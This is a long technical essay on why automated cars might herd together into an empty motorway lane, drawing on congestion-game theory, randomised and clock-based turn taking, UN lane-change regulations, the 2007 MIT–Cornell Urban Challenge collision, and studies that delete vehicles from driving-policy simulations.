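Game theory can explain why the same cars would swing together if they all moved at the same time but settle down if they took turns. In a congestion game, players choose among shared resources, and how well each player does depends on how many others choose the same one. Here the resources are the three lanes. For simplicity, suppose that the middle lane really is empty, each of the twelve cars can choose any lane, and a car does better when fewer others share its lane. A car's best reply is then the lane that has the fewest other cars now.

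At the start, each outer lane holds six cars, so every car has a cost of 6. A car that moved to the middle lane alone would have a cost of 1. If all twelve make their best reply at once, they all enter the middle lane and each has a cost of 12. Both outer lanes are now empty, so every car leaves the middle lane on the next turn. If each returns to its old lane, the cars are back where they started after two turns.

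If the cars move one at a time, four moves are enough:

| Position | Left | Middle | Right | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 0 | 6 | 42 |
| A car moves from the left | 5 | 1 | 6 | 37 |
| A car moves from the right | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |
| A car moves from the left | 4 | 3 | 5 | 31 |
| A car moves from the right | 4 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Instead, all twelve move at once from the start | 0 | 12 | 0 | 78 |

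The last column uses a quantity that Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973 and that game theorists now call a potential. For each lane, add up the costs that cars would have if they joined one by one, then add the lanes together:

$$\Phi = \sum_{\text{lanes}} (1 + 2 + \dots + n_{\text{lane}})$$

When the first car leaves the left lane, the potential loses a 6 and gains a 1, so it falls by 5. The car's own cost also falls by 5, from 6 to 1. The two changes are equal whenever a single car moves. A car moves only if it lowers its own cost, so every move also lowers the potential. Twelve cars can be arranged in three lanes in only finitely many ways, so the potential cannot keep falling, and the moves must stop. They stop at a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in this game has four cars in each lane.

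The argument fails when cars move at the same time, because each car's expected cost of 1 is correct only if no other car moves. Each of the twelve cars predicts a lower cost for itself, but when they all move, the potential rises from 42 to 78.

Real cars also have to cross the lanes between them and their target lane. If each move covers only one lane, some sequences of moves stop with three cars on the left, four in the middle and five on the right. A car on the right would gain by reaching the left lane, but it would gain nothing from moving to the middle first.

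Cycles like this also occur outside traffic. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) gives an example in which five players reply simultaneously and return to their starting choices after two rounds. It describes such cycles as well known, even in games that have a potential function.

Simultaneous replies do not always cycle. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies games with random payoffs. With two players and enough options, the replies quickly entered a two-step cycle. With three or more players, the replies quickly reached an equilibrium with high probability in simulations. The twelve-car game has many players and still cycles, presumably because its payoffs are far from random. All the cars face the same costs, so they all reply the same way. Cars with varied destinations and surroundings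 might settle even if they all decided at once.

However, cars that take turns choosing lanes can have trouble settling when their destinations differ. *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics* (2008) considers congestion games in which players value the resources differently, as cars heading for different exits would. When these players respond one at a time, their choices can repeat in a cycle. If the next player to move is chosen at random, they still reach an equilibrium with probability one.

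### Computing the equilibrium in advance

Some recent planning methods compute an equilibrium before the cars drive, so that the cars don't have to find one by trial and error on the road. For example, Yan and Liu's driving rewards give the game a potential. An exact potential normally requires symmetry, meaning that each car affects the other equally, which is unrealistic for a lorry and a small car.

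*Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. It uses a single function to approximate each vehicle's gain from changing its policy, with an error of at most *α*. Minimising that function gives a set of policies in which no vehicle can gain more than *α* by changing only its own policy. The bound *α* grows as the interactions become more asymmetric, but rescaling the vehicles' objectives can reduce it, sometimes to zero. If the interactions are symmetric, the total cost is at most twice that of full cooperation.

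This approach could help the twelve cars, because one joint calculation selects compatible policies for all of them. It would also avoid the two-car problem in which each planner settles on a different equilibrium. But every car must use policies from the same calculation, which is a form of coordination before the drive. In Hu and colleagues' model, each policy also depends only on the vehicle's own state. Losing sight of a neighbour would not trigger a lane change, but the policy also could not react if that neighbour did something unexpected.

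Equilibrium models also describe lane choice across whole traffic flows. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) models motorway sections where an entry ramp is close to an exit. Through traffic in the lane nearest the ramps can stay there and face the merging cars, or move over. Human drivers choose whatever is quickest for them, while automated cars act together to reduce the total delay. As the share of automated cars grows, the delay stays flat over wide ranges of that share and falls only at certain thresholds.

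The model describes how traffic divides after everyone has adjusted, so we cannot use it to tell whether cars overshoot while adjusting. It also assumes that the automated cars coordinate. The twelve independent planners behave more like Wang and colleagues' human drivers, except that they all react at the same moment.

### Choosing at random

A simple way to stop twelve identical decisions is for each planner to make a random draw. If each of the twelve cars moves to the middle lane with probability 1/3, four move on average, which matches the equilibrium. The actual number varies, with a standard deviation of

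$$\sqrt{12 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 1.6$$

Between three and five cars move in about 64 per cent of cases, and seven or more move in about 7 per cent. All twelve move in only about one case in 530,000, so the draw nearly eliminates the full surge without any messages between the cars.

*Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (2016) studies this kind of updating in games. It compares the method to cellular automata in which only some cells update at each step. T4 applies the same randomness to lane changing.

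Random choice does much less to prevent conflicts between individual cars. Suppose the twelve cars form six pairs, with one car on the left directly opposite one on the right. If each car moves with probability 1/3, both cars in a pair move with probability 1/9, and the chance that at least one pair heads for the same space is about 51 per cent. Lowering each car's probability of moving to 0.1 reduces this to about 6 per cent, but then only one or two cars use the lane at first.

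If a planner makes a new draw in each cycle, a car that fails one draw soon succeeds in another. At five cycles a second and a probability of 1/3, more than eight of the twelve cars would start within half a second, on average, which is barely better than having no draw. To prevent this, a car that fails would have to wait until it could detect the others' movements, perhaps a second or more, before drawing again.

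This waiting is the main drawback. Rickert and colleagues considered lowering *p*<sub>change</sub> to 0.1, because lane changes in their asymmetric model were about ten times as frequent as in real traffic. They rejected the idea because a driver would then follow a slower car for ten seconds on average before changing lanes. A car alone beside an empty lane would also wait needlessly, unless its planner could tell whether other cars were likely to move into that lane. The right probability depends on the number of such cars, and a planner may not be able to detect them all.

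The draws must also be independent. If identical software started every car's random number generator from the same seed, the cars could all draw the same numbers and move together. Random choice also doesn't correct the false input, so if the middle lane still holds hidden vehicles, four cars on average would steer towards them instead of twelve.

Developers would have a reasonable case to make to regulators for such a random draw in voluntary lane changes, provided both options have already passed the planner's safety checks. The draw would then decide only whether the car changes lanes or stays where it is. Radio devices use randomness in a similar way, waiting for random intervals to avoid transmitting at the same time. Developers could record each draw so that investigators could replay an incident exactly. Testing would take longer, because engineers would need to run the same scene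 many times to see the range of outcomes.

Random choice is much harder to defend if the draw is itself the safety measure. Few regulators would likely accept a one-in-nine chance that two cars head for the same space, even if the fleet average looked good. Developers could more plausibly present random choice as a way to spread traffic over the lanes, with a separate check to prevent collisions. Random choice would also be hard to defend for a car that must change lanes to reach its exit, since a run of failed draws could make the car miss it.

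### Taking turns by the clock

Cars can also avoid moving into the same space by taking turns on a fixed schedule. *Emerging cooperation on the road by myopic local interactions* (Rabinovich and Bruckstein, 2022) shows how identical vehicles could do this without exchanging messages. The vehicles move on a grid of slots and detect only the four neighbouring slots. Each has three bits of memory. Two count time steps from 0 to 3 repeatedly, and the third records the vehicle's direction. All the counters are synchronized, and the rules ensure that vehicles never make colliding moves in the same time step.

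Rabinovich and Bruckstein prove that, on roads with at least three lanes, every vehicle that needs the exit lane eventually reaches it. They assume that every vehicle is automated and runs the same algorithm, that the exit lane has enough room, and that roadside equipment marks the ends of each group of vehicles. Satellite navigation could supply the shared clock, but manufacturers would still have to agree on the rules.

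A clock that only separates moves to the right from moves to the left would not stop herding. Suppose cars in the congestion game may move right in one time slot and left in the next. In the first slot, all six cars on the left enter the middle lane. The six cars on the right then stay where they are because the middle lane is full. But the left lane is now empty, so in the second slot the six cars in the middle move back. The clock has prevented the two groups from colliding, but one group still moves back and forth.

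Combining the clock with random choice solves both problems in this simplified game. If each car moves with probability 1/3, on average two cars enter from the left in the first slot and two from the right in the second, leaving about four in each lane. Cars from opposite sides never move at the same time. TRANSIMS uses both methods, though a simulator can impose a clock on its cars far more easily than a road authority could. On a real road, each slot would also have to last long enough for the second group to detect the first group's moves.

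### Shared software

Herding occurs only if the twelve planners make similar decisions, and shared software is an obvious reason they might. A fleet operator benefits from running the same version on many cars because it simplifies maintenance and makes their behaviour more predictable, but the cars then also share the software's errors.

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe this risk for groups of AI agents built on large language models, and call it monoculture collapse. In one of their examples, five fraud detection agents derived from one model all miss a new type of fraud, and their agreement makes the result look reliable. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity bias, in which agents influence each other as they interact. This is close to the distinction between common response and copying.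 Their report is about software agents within a single organisation, so it offers an analogy for vehicle fleets rather than evidence about them.

The twelve cars may not need identical software to make the same choice, though. In the MOBIL example with the middle-lane vehicles missing, the incentive to change lanes was 1.1 m/s² and the threshold was 0.2. The incentive stays between 1.0 and 1.7 at any politeness setting from 0 to 1, so planners from different manufacturers could have very different settings and still all choose to move, as long as their thresholds were below 1.0. A keep-right rule would need a constant above 0.9 m/s² to keep the cars in the right lane from moving.

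Differences between planners matter more when the decision is close. If the incentive were only slightly above 0.2, small variations in the settings would lead some cars to change lanes and others to stay. To get the same effect when the incentive is 1.1, manufacturers would have to spread the thresholds so widely that some cars would often stay behind slow traffic when the next lane was free.

Shared software may matter more for the timing, since it gives the cars the same deletion limit and planning rate. If one manufacturer's tracker deleted a lost vehicle after half a second and another's after two seconds, the first manufacturer's cars would be well into their lane changes before the second manufacturer's trackers deleted the lost vehicles. The second manufacturer's cars could then detect the other cars entering the middle lane, even if they could no longer detect the vehicles that had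 been there.

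## What happens when several cars start for the same lane

The strongest objection to the twelve-car scene is that each planner keeps checking after it decides to change lanes. It signals, remeasures the gap several times a second and can steer back. If the first car to move made the rest hold back, only one or two cars would enter the middle lane. Whether this happens depends on how close together the cars start and how long each takes to detect another moving sideways.

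### How many cars start before the first is detected

Suppose the twelve cars start at random moments within 2 seconds, and each needs 0.8 seconds to detect another's sideways movement. Every car that starts within 0.8 seconds of the first does so without any sign of it. If the starts spread over *W* seconds and the detection delay is *d*, the average number of cars that have started when the others can first react is about

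$$1 + 12 \times \frac{d}{W}$$

as long as *d* is well below *W*. Here that gives 5.8, so about six cars are already moving. If the starts spread over 10 seconds, only about two are. If all twelve start within 0.1 seconds, all twelve are moving long before any of them can detect another.

The objection therefore holds for drivers who react at different times, but it is weak for a fleet whose cars all run the same version of the software, because they would share a deletion limit and start changing lanes almost together.

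The 0.8 seconds is an illustration, but it is close to a figure in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car on the motorway while a driver stays ready to take over. The regulation requires the car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in, provided the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the vehicle intrudes into the lane. This is a legal minimum for one manoeuvre, not a measurement of how fast any real car detects a lane change.

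Real lane changes also begin more gently than the 3-second one used so far. In *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025) tested cars on a motorway near Nashville in which the system steers through the lane change while a human driver supervises. One of the five systems took around 5 seconds and the others took 7 seconds or more. The curves they fitted to the sideways speeds imply that the quickest car needs about 1.2 seconds to move 23 centimetres, which is hard to tell apart from drifting, and that one of the slower cars needs about 1.7 seconds. If the cars' starts are spread over 2 seconds, about eight of the twelve would be moving before the others could react with the shorter delay, and about eleven with the longer one. These times are rough because the beginning of such a curve is hard to fit.

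### Two cars aiming for one gap

Slow lane changes also have an advantage, because they leave more time to turn back. Suppose two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, are level with each other on either side of the middle lane and start moving into it at the same moment. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the cars touch once each has moved 2.6 metres sideways. The table assumes that both steer back with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², the limit to aim for in a lane change under UN Regulation 157.

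| Seconds after starting | 3-second lane change | Quickest car tested | A slower car tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car has moved 23 cm | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Last moment to steer back | 1.15 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Sides touch | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.8 |

Even in the first column, each car has about 0.65 seconds between showing a clear movement and the last moment to steer back. Two cars with working sensors should therefore usually avoid each other, so the objection is right on this point. A collision would need a further failure, such as a blocked sensor or a wrong forecast.

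Which car should give way remains unsettled. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) discusses the case where two cars plan to enter the same part of a lane and neither has a clear right-of-way advantage. It notes that human drivers usually settle such conflicts first come, first served. But if two planners start within a tenth of a second of each other, neither car is visibly first.

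UN Regulation 157 is meant to prevent this conflict. A car may cross the lane marking only if it predicts that the space will stay free throughout the manoeuvre. For example, it may not cross if a vehicle two lanes over is about to move into the same space, which it has to judge from that vehicle's indicator, its movement and the surrounding traffic. If the car can't assess the indicator of a vehicle in the relevant area, it generally has to stay in its lane, unless that vehicle's movement clearly poses no conflict. The MOBIL rule has no comparable test.

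These lane-change rules took effect on 4 January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. They would probably prevent most of the surge if all twelve cars followed them, because each car would signal before moving sideways. But they don't apply to cars in the United States, and they leave priority to national traffic rules.

### Aborting and retrying together

If two cars run the same software and detect each other at the same moment, both will probably turn back. The middle lane then looks open again, and both cars still have slow traffic ahead, so they try again. If both waited the same fixed time before each new attempt, they would meet in the middle every time.

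Random waiting times help, much as randomised lane choice does. Suppose each car waits for up to 2 seconds, and one gets through if it starts at least 0.8 seconds before the other. The chance that they clash again is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.8}{2}\right)^2 = 0.64$$

so they need almost three attempts on average. Waiting for up to 10 seconds reduces the chance of another clash to about 15 per cent, but keeps both cars behind slow traffic for longer.

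A car that aborts a lane change also needs room to move back. UN Regulation 157 lets it return to its starting lane if traffic allows. In the MOBIL example, the car behind accelerates at 0.7 m/s² once the car in front moves out. It gains a little over 2 metres in 2.6 seconds, so the space should still be open if the car in front aborts early.

There is little road evidence on how automated cars abort lane changes in response to each other. Mattas and colleagues recorded a few interrupted lane changes in one car, but the driver took over the steering each time, and the videos showed no safety reason for the takeover.

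One near miss at the 2007 Urban Challenge shows how a gap can close after a car has checked it. A driverless car called Ben checked for space and began to move into the right lane, where the organisers had just stopped another car, Knight Rider, by radio, expecting Ben to pass on the left. Fletcher and colleagues report that the organisers then stopped Ben in time to prevent a collision. Because the organisers intervened, the incident doesn't show whether Ben would have aborted the move by itself.

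### Braking for a car that moves in

Suppose no car aborts its lane change and the cars from the two sides happen to fit between each other. At the spacing in the MOBIL example, they would be as tightly packed as if they had merged into a full middle lane, so every car except the leader would start braking at 3.8 m/s².

Vehicles coming up from behind face a harder problem. A newer UN rule, Regulation 171, sets a critical distance for systems that assist a driver. Mattas and colleagues give it as

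$$s = \Delta u\,t_r + \frac{\Delta u^2}{2b} + u\,t_G$$

where Δ*u* is the speed at which the follower is closing in, *t*<sub>r</sub> its reaction time of 1.4 seconds, *b* its braking rate of 3 m/s², *u* the lane-changing car's speed and *t*<sub>G</sub> a safety gap of 1 second. If the follower drives at 120 km/h and the other car enters at 90 km/h, the three terms are 11.7, 11.6 and 25 metres. The follower must therefore be at least 48.2 metres behind when the lane change starts.

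Two lane changes that each look acceptable can leave a third vehicle without enough room. The formula assumes that the car moving in keeps its speed, but in a mass lane change another car may enter just ahead of it from the other side. Suppose the first car then brakes at 3 m/s² for 2 seconds and slows to 68 km/h. If the follower reacts after 1.4 seconds and also brakes at 3 m/s², it uses up the whole 48.2 metres and just touches the first car. To keep a one-second gap, the follower would have to brake at 6.8 m/s², and UN Regulation 157 classes anything above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

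Even one car changing lanes can make the car behind it brake. Mattas and colleagues analysed 161 lane changes in which another test car was less than 100 metres behind in the target lane. Both human drivers and assistance systems sometimes changed lanes when the gap to that car was shorter than the critical distance, although Regulation 171 did not apply to these American cars. All three systems with enough data made the following cars slow down, usually gently. In one case the following car braked harder than 3 m/s², and the team considered the situation too dangerous to repeat.

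### Lost road capacity

Lane changes can reduce the number of vehicles a road carries even when there is no collision. *On the quantification of the spatiotemporal impact of a single discretionary lane change* (2024) describes a case in which a vehicle's lane change disturbed the follower in its new lane for 10.5 seconds but did not disturb the follower in its old lane.

Mattas and colleagues review several earlier studies that link lane changes to wider slowdowns. Mauch and Cassidy found that lane changes near junctions correlate strongly with waves of slower traffic. Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad attributed drops in capacity near a merge mainly to vehicles moving across from the outer lane. Laval and Daganzo showed that a car can act as a moving bottleneck while it accelerates to the speed of its new lane.

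At such a bottleneck, if a car enters at 70 km/h and accelerates at 1 m/s² to the lane's speed of 90 km/h, the vehicle ahead pulls away by about 15 metres, or 0.6 seconds of unused road at 90 km/h. Twelve cars entering separately could waste about 7 seconds, enough for three or four cars at the spacing in the example. A row that enters and accelerates together would open only one such space, at its head, so clustering doesn't simply multiply this loss. Clustering probably does more harm through the braking.

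Human drivers also change lanes in clusters when they respond to the same thing. *Analysis of lane-change conflict between cars and trucks at merging section* (2022) uses drone video and describes drivers moving to the inner lanes to avoid vehicles joining from a slip road. The conflicts move inwards with them along the section. These drivers can see the traffic they are avoiding, so their behaviour is comparable to a dropout only in that several vehicles respond to the same thing.

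Li, Dong and Wu (2023), in *Hybrid System Stability Analysis of Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, analysed how the timing of lane changes affects the smoothness of traffic. They modelled two circular lanes, each 400 metres long with 19 human-driven cars that never change lanes. One automated car switches between the lanes at fixed intervals and smooths the traffic in whichever lane it occupies. They measured instability by adding the variance of the gaps between cars to the variance of the cars' speeds.

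| Time between switches | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Stable | The car acts almost as if it were in both lanes |
| 8.5 seconds | Unstable | It leaves before it has smoothed out the disturbance |
| 30 seconds | Stable | It has enough time to settle each lane |
| 120 seconds | Unstable | Waves build up in the lane without it |

A car can therefore disturb both the lane it leaves and the lane it enters. At the 8.5-second interval, departures raised the instability measure by about 54 on average, and arrivals raised it by about 13.

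Li and colleagues studied only one car changing lanes, but their measure, the variance of the gaps between cars, suggests why clustering could matter. Suppose 20 cars circle one of these lanes with equal gaps of 20 metres. If six cars from different parts of the circle leave, six gaps double to 40 metres and the variance rises from 0 to about 98. If six neighbouring cars leave, they open a single gap of 140 metres and the variance rises to about 955. The cars behind would accelerate into that space and might later have to brake. These figures describe only the moment after the cars leave, not how long the disturbance lasts. The model treats cars as points that change lanes instantly, so it can't represent two of them competing for a gap.

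### The MIT–Cornell collision

Continued checking helps only if each car correctly predicts the other's movement. At the 2007 Urban Challenge, MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet were both replanning about ten times a second when they collided at low speed. Fletcher and colleagues, who came from both teams, used the cars' logs to reconstruct what each planner had calculated.

Skynet was ahead, partway through a turn at an intersection. Its software had drawn the lane too narrow around the bend, and concrete barriers took up much of the remaining width. Small errors in the laser data made the path look blocked, so Skynet waited. Talos should have queued behind the human-driven car that was following Skynet. But a bug had made the lane 3 metres too wide in Talos's map, so its planner found room to pass. At the stop line, Talos detected no traffic approaching from the left and planned a path around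 Skynet, which its software treated as a stationary obstacle.

As Talos pulled out, a slight change in the laser data made Skynet's path look clear, and Skynet set off. Its planner did not allow for Talos, which was outside Skynet's lane boundary and not yet in Skynet's planned path. Skynet's side sensors gave a weak estimate of Talos's position and no estimate of its speed, so Skynet began tracking Talos as a moving object only 1 second before the impact.

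Both cars were now heading for the same outgoing lane. Talos turned right to enter it at a shallow angle while Skynet moved forward. Talos's planner ran out of safe paths 0.55 seconds before the impact. Its emergency plan was to brake hard while keeping the steering from its last workable path, which led towards Skynet. Talos had slowed from only about 2 m/s to 1.5 m/s when the cars collided.

The teams named seven contributing factors. Four concerned Talos: the map bug, its inability to track slow vehicles, its failure to anticipate that a stopped car might move, and lane limits that left it too few ways to avoid Skynet. The other three were Skynet's phantom obstacles, its narrow model of the lane, and its failure to allow for a car moving beside it. The teams considered all but the map bug hard design trade-offs. Relaxing the lane limits in an emergency, for example, would have given Talos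 more options.

In this collision, two experimental cars moved into the same lane, and neither planner had correctly predicted what the other car would do. No group of vehicles had dropped out beforehand. Separate teams had written the cars' software, so planners can make mistakes that together cause a collision even when they don't share code.

People at the race were more cautious around stopped robots. After the organisers halted Skynet on the wrong side of the road, a driver following another robot mounted the kerb to get past Skynet, although there was room on the road. Other drivers could not make eye contact with the robots, so they watched the front wheels to judge where each robot would go. Fletcher and colleagues suggest that cars could instead transmit their planned movements, which would let a car claim a gap by radio before moving into it.

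## What simulations that remove vehicles show, and what they miss

Researchers have tested how planners respond when vehicles drop out by deleting vehicles from recorded scenes in simulation. A planner that follows the MOBIL rule moves into the empty lane. Planners that learned to drive from data can respond differently, and some drive worse on an emptier road. The MIT–Cornell collision is not evidence of how planners respond to dropouts, because no vehicles had dropped out before it.

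### Leaving one car alone on the road

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two driving policies, neural networks that turn observations of the road into driving actions. One learned by behaviour cloning, which is copying recorded human driving. The other learned by reinforcement learning, which is trying actions in a simulator and receiving rewards for good results.

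The scenes are 9-second recordings of traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, each with up to 128 vehicles. Jeon and colleagues excluded scenes with traffic lights or overpasses because of limits in their simulator, and about 90,000 scenes remained. They trained each policy several times on different amounts of data, then let it drive in scenes it had not trained on. In the table, progress is the share of the starting distance to the goal that the car had covered by the end.

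| Policy | Training scenes | Left the road | Hit a vehicle | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100 | 35.2% | 18.3% | 56% |
| Behaviour cloning | 80,000 | 6.5% | 7.3% | 81% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 8.8% | 9.1% | 52% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 3.4% | 2.3% | 99% |

These results are for scenes with all the traffic present. Jeon and colleagues then removed a random fraction of the vehicles from each of 10,000 scenes, up to the point where the test car drove alone. When the car was alone, both policies left the road more often and made worse progress towards the goal, even though an emptier road should be easier to drive on. The decline was smaller for policies trained on more data. Jeon and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no table of values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

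The policies may rely on the presence of other vehicles in ways that have little to do with avoiding them. Recorded scenes nearly always contain several vehicles, so the policies get almost no training in driving alone.

The researchers took the 100 scenes where performance dropped most and used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state, to estimate where the policy planned to be over the next 1 to 4 seconds. In the illustrated scene, the lone car crashes after about 4 seconds, and its decoded plan no longer leads to the goal. With traffic present, the car also crashes, at about 6 seconds, but its decoded plan still leads to the goal and soon matches the recorded route again. This is one example from the worst cases, so it illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it.

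### What this changes for the twelve cars

If the twelve cars used learned policies, a dropout might send some into the middle lane and cause others to drift off the road or lose their way. If they all ran the same network, these failures could also begin at the same moment, which would be dangerous but would not be herding. Jeon and colleagues did not count lane changes, so their results don't show how often a learned policy takes an empty lane.

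They also don't specify whether the vehicles disappeared before the drive or partway through it. The timing may make little difference for these two policies, because they have little memory. The reinforcement-learning policy uses only the current observation, and the behaviour-cloning policy uses the last five, which cover half a second. Half a second after a mid-drive dropout, neither policy would have any record of the missing vehicles. A planner with a longer memory could behave quite differently.

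Another of their experiments suggests that some learned policies are slow to move into free space. They altered a policy's internal representation of a nearby vehicle and checked whether its decoded plan changed. In some cases the change should have made the car speed up, for example because the vehicle ahead now appeared to be moving away faster. The behaviour-cloning policy's plan sped up in only 4 of 15 such cases, compared with 11 of 16 for the reinforcement-learning policy. The probe used to decode the plans divides the road into squares 12.5 metres wide, so it would miss small increases in speed.

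Jeon and colleagues also looked at how long before a collision the policies registered the other vehicle. In the behaviour-cloning policy, the signal for that vehicle became clear only in the last second. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but based on far fewer collisions. This weakens the argument that cars will hold back once they detect each other, because a policy can have another car in its input and still respond too late.

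Removing a road user may also change nothing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) deleted one pedestrian from each of 246 scenes recorded in Singapore and compared the plans of six driving policies with and without that pedestrian. Repeating this at different speeds gave 4,428 combinations of scene, policy and speed. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of where the pedestrian later was. With the pedestrian present, only 15 of those 787 (1.9 per cent) counted as genuine avoidance. A policy that barely responds to a road user won't respond much to losing one either, so if it doesn't herd after a dropout, the reason might be that it was already ignoring the traffic.

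### Earlier tests on forecasts

Deletion tests began with software that forecasts a car's path. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people to watch each scene in a large Waymo set and mark every road user that could influence the recording car. They counted a road user as "causal" if any of the five marked it. On average, only 13 per cent of road users qualified.

They then deleted different groups of road users and had several models forecast the recording car's path again. Each model proposed six paths, and its error was the average distance between the real path and the closest of the six. The table gives the average size of the change in error per scene, counting improvements and declines alike.

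| Road users deleted | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| All causal ones | 0.145 m |
| All non-causal ones | 0.131 m |
| As many non-causal ones as there were causal ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 m |

Deleting non-causal road users should not have changed the forecasts, since the driver would have taken the same path without them. Yet the change in the second row was 25 to 38 per cent of a model's original error. This is hard to see in the overall average. For one model, MultiPath++, average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because better forecasts in about 43 per cent of scenes partly offset worse ones in many others. In most scenes the error changed little, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as 8 metres.

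Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that the models use other vehicles to work out where the road is, even though they also receive a detailed map. In some scenes, deleting vehicles led a model to forecast paths that broke the rules of the road. This explanation would fit the finding from four years later that policies leave the road more often when they drive alone.

Their benchmark doesn't fully reproduce a dropout. They deleted each road user for the whole scene rather than partway through, and they scored only the forecast, without testing how a car would drive using it.

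More recent forecasting models have the same weakness. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) found that removing all the surrounding road users raised the average error by 28 per cent for one model trained on Waymo data and by 25 per cent for another. Some increase is reasonable, because the real drivers were reacting to the traffic that the models could no longer use. The error of BeTop, which predicts two vehicles jointly, rose by 24 per cent, so joint prediction does not remove the dependence on neighbours. Jost and colleagues also found that many neighbours made the forecasts worse. Keeping only the helpful ones gave better results than keeping them all, but identifying them required knowing the real path in advance.

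### Training with missing or uncontrolled vehicles

Deleting vehicles during training makes a model less sensitive to losing them. Roelofs and colleagues trained a version of MultiPath++ while randomly dropping stationary road users, each with a probability of 0.1. When they later deleted the non-causal road users, the average change in error was 0.183 metres instead of 0.226. Training on more data also helped. Randomly dropping road users needs no human labels, but it trains the model mainly on losing parked cars, while the twelve cars lose moving ones.

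Control dropout has a similar name but addresses a different problem. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to world models, which here are neural networks that learn to simulate traffic. During training, such a model usually controls every car in the scene, so it can come to rely on all of them cooperating. Control dropout gives each car some probability of following its recorded path instead, so the model has to simulate the others around it, but every vehicle stays in the input.

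To measure the problem, Schofield and colleagues simulated each scene twice. In the first simulation the model controlled every car, and in the second the test car followed its recorded path. They counted the model as confused if its realism score fell by more than 0.05 in the second simulation, whether or not the score included the test car.

| World model | Realism score | Confused in |
|---|---|---|
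| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% of scenes |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

Control dropout with a probability of 0.1 cut the confusion rate by more than half and barely changed the realism score. SMART did not need control dropout, which Schofield and colleagues attribute to its training, where it predicts from recorded movements instead of its own earlier predictions. GUMP scored higher than TrafficBots for realism, but its confusion rate was about twice as high, so a high realism score does not mean that a model can handle cars it does not control.

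Vehicles vanish from the twelve planners' inputs, and each planner controls only one of the cars that respond. Training with deleted vehicles prepares a planner for the first problem. Control dropout could help with the second, but Schofield and colleagues tested it only on a traffic simulator, not on a planner.

### One car against recorded traffic

In a common kind of test, one car runs the planner and all the others replay their recorded paths. This test cannot show whether cars would herd into the same lane, because only one car makes decisions. If the tester deletes the middle-lane traffic from that car's input, the car may move into the middle lane, but the other cars will still follow paths chosen by drivers who could see that traffic.

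Testers could partly predict what twelve cars would do together by running the same scene twelve times, testing a different car each time. If each car moves into the lane when tested alone, all twelve would probably start moving into the lane at the same time, because they commit before they can detect each other. The combined results would still not show how many cars would back out, whether any would collide, or how the traffic behind them would react.

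Recorded cars also can't get out of the way, which can make a planner look worse than it is. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report that 2.25 per cent of cars collided in Waymo scenes where all 32 cars ran copies of their policy. When one car ran the policy against recorded traffic from another dataset, nuPlan, the rate was 9.53 per cent. They attribute the high rate to recorded cars that don't react, but some of the gap may reflect differences in roads and traffic between the two datasets.

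### Copies of one policy

If every car runs a copy of the planner, all twelve can respond to the dropout and to each other. Herding can then occur in the test, but the test may also hide or exaggerate it.

A simulation in which every car runs a copy of the same policy can hide herding, because the copies may have learned to fit in with each other. Many policies learn by self-play, in which copies of one policy practice driving together. Jeon and colleagues found that cars trained this way were easier to predict than cars in recorded traffic, and suggest that they may be more predictable to each other. For example, two copies on either side of a gap might have learned that the car on the left always goes first. That convention would work in the simulation but fail on a road where other cars expect the car on the right to go first.

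A simulation can miss even more when a single model controls all the cars. In one of Schofield and colleagues' examples, the model drove the test car through a junction without slowing down. When the test car followed its recorded path instead, it stopped for a yellow light and the simulated car behind drove into it. A model that controls all twelve cars could likewise simulate a smooth outcome that twelve separate planners would not reach.

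The test can exaggerate herding because copies share the same deletion limit, thresholds and training, which would differ between manufacturers on a real road.

Marvi and colleagues tried to make self-play more varied. In each training run, half the cars received an extra reward for making their three nearest neighbours less certain about what to do. The other half learned to drive among them without that reward. Compared with a policy trained by ordinary self-play, the resulting policy reached its goal more often in the nuPlan test (99.2 per cent against 98.3), but collided slightly more often in the Waymo test with 32 copies (2.25 per cent against 1.92).

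This method trains a policy on a wider range of situations, but all the cars still run the same policy in the final test. It could make each car better at handling a sudden surge without making the cars any less likely to start one together.

### Cars from different developers

Another option is to test each developer's car against a published reference car. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) shows that two cars can each be safe with the reference car but unsafe with each other. One of the paper's cases is a line of cars that all brake in an emergency. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

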